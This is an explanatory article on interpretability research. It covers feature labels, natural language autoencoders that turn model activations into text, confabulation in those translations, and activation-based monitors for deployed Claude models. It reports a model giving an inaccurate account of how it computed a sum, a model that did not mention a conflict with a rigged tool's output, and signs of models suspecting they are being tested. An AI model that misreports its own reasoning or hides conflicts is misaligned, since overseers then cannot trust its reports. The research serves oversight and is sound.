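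The figures measure how many neurons have a function that someone can describe, not how many labels would pass Huang and colleagues' second test. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes the work but notes that people wanted to interpret these models partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A label that fits a neuron's activity on ordinary text is weaker evidence of how the neuron will respond to input unlike any in the sample.

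### What Claude wrote about adding, and what it did

Asking a model how it works is risky, though it would take far less effort than labelling the model's parts. Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* shows why. It traced how features influenced one another inside the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku as the model worked out sums such as 36 + 59.

One set of features in the model estimated that the answer was somewhere in the low nineties. Another set computed the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it instead described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

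The model's answer was right, but the method it described, though valid for addition, wasn't the one it had used. The model need not have been trying to deceive anyone. Its training text contains many explanations of carrying that it can imitate, but nothing that shows it how to arrange its own features. MYCIN could avoid this kind of mistake because its explanations came from a record of the rules it had tried.

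Reading the explanation more carefully or checking the sum could not have revealed the error, so the researchers had to examine the model's internal computation. Their account also depends on labels that people attached to features, such as "ends in 5", but these labels lead to predictions that an experiment can refute. In another example, the model correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced the features they had labelled "Texas" with the ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. If the label "Texas" had been wrong, the swap should not have had that effect.

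### Turning internal activity into text

Labelling features one by one limits people to a fixed list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method developed at Anthropic that translates a model's activity at one point directly into a few short paragraphs. It uses two copies of the model. The first turns the activity, a long list of numbers *h*, into text. The second sees only the text and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training reduces the average of

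‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the rebuilt version. The researchers report success as the share of the variation in *h* that the rebuilt numbers capture, which is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for a perfect copy. It rose from about 0.3–0.4 at the start of this training to 0.6–0.8.

The formula does not require the text to be true or even to be in English. When the researchers skipped a preparatory stage, some runs produced garbled text that still improved the score. In that stage, the two copies learn from another Claude model's summaries of what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. The translator therefore starts from one model's guesses about another, and the researchers accept that this introduces unknown biases.

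Even so, the translations have helped people find real causes. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The translations showed it representing the user as a native Russian speaker long before the reply began. This made the researchers suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. This is the case in the paper closest to what an expert did with TEIRESIAS, because a readable description helped people find a particular fault.

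In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a software tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the translations, it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. The researchers then traced the influence of individual features and found that a feature for "ends with 91" was active while the model was still reading the question. Agreement between two such different methods is good evidence for the translations' account, though confirming it required the more laborious method of tracing features.

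The researchers also edited a translation of Opus 4.6's activity. Before the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, the translation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", converted the original and edited text back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activity. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

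### Can a false description still rebuild the numbers?

The translations contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean royal records, one translation included a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared again at neighbouring points in the text. Removing a true claim usually made the rebuilt numbers less accurate than removing a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

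*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the rebuilding test shows that a description picks out the right internal state, but not that the state does what the description says. Suppose the translator wrote "a sad sailor" whenever the model was about to give an even number. The second copy could learn the connection and rebuild the internal state perfectly. The phrase would work like a gensym, except that people would take it for an explanation.

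Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the text or translating it into French, and the rebuilt numbers got only slightly worse, so the system probably doesn't rely on exact wording. This test would not rule out a code like the sailor, because a paraphrase such as "an unhappy seaman" would preserve it. The Texas and California test is better because it changes the state and checks whether the model behaves as the description predicts. The edited couplet is the same kind of test, but its result was weaker.

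Several groups tried to measure the problem more closely in 2026. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges separately whether each claim is true and whether it comes from the activity itself. A translator can make a true claim that doesn't come from the activity, for example by correctly guessing that a text is about medicine from the rest of its own description. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training with the standard method progressed, descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details. Anthropic's team had found a roughly constant rate of false claims, so the trend may depend on the model or on how researchers count. On three families of models, Lek and colleagues' alternative training method kept the gains in usefulness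 and slowed the growth in unsupported details.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the translations could reveal that a hint had misled a model, or that a model had made something up without saying so. Their versions, which can use several layers and points in the text, did better, and their translations contained fewer false claims. Longer training helped at first but later worsened results on some of these tests, so a rising score for the rebuilt numbers does not reliably indicate better translations.

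Descriptions are hardest to check where they would be most useful. People can check a claim about the input against the input itself, but they have nothing to compare with a claim that the model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore varied things that should affect such a belief. Signs of the belief appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, including 7 where the model never wrote that it suspected a test, compared with 4% of ordinary coding sessions. The signs tended to become rarer when the researchers made the test questions more realistic. These results support using the label "suspects a test" to compare tests, but they do not show what the model believed in any one transcript, and the researchers do not claim that they do.

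Related tools produce single words instead of paragraphs. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" for reading the concepts in a model's middle layers. It works better mostly because it discards groups of activity that give poor readings, and it also filters out spurious words. The shorter output leaves less room for invented detail, but the filter could also remove a correct word that seems implausible.

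### How far Anthropic relies on these tools

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted its main effort to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was proving more practical.

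Lindsey argues that the question is urgent because newer models do more of their work without writing it down, so people learn less from their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

Tools that translate activity into text now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The 2026 autoencoders also write about 500 tokens of description for each point they examine, so covering every point in a text longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical. In the test where Opus 4.6 did sometimes write that it suspected it was being tested, the researchers translated only 50 points from each long response,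 and they detected the suspicion less often than someone who just read the response.
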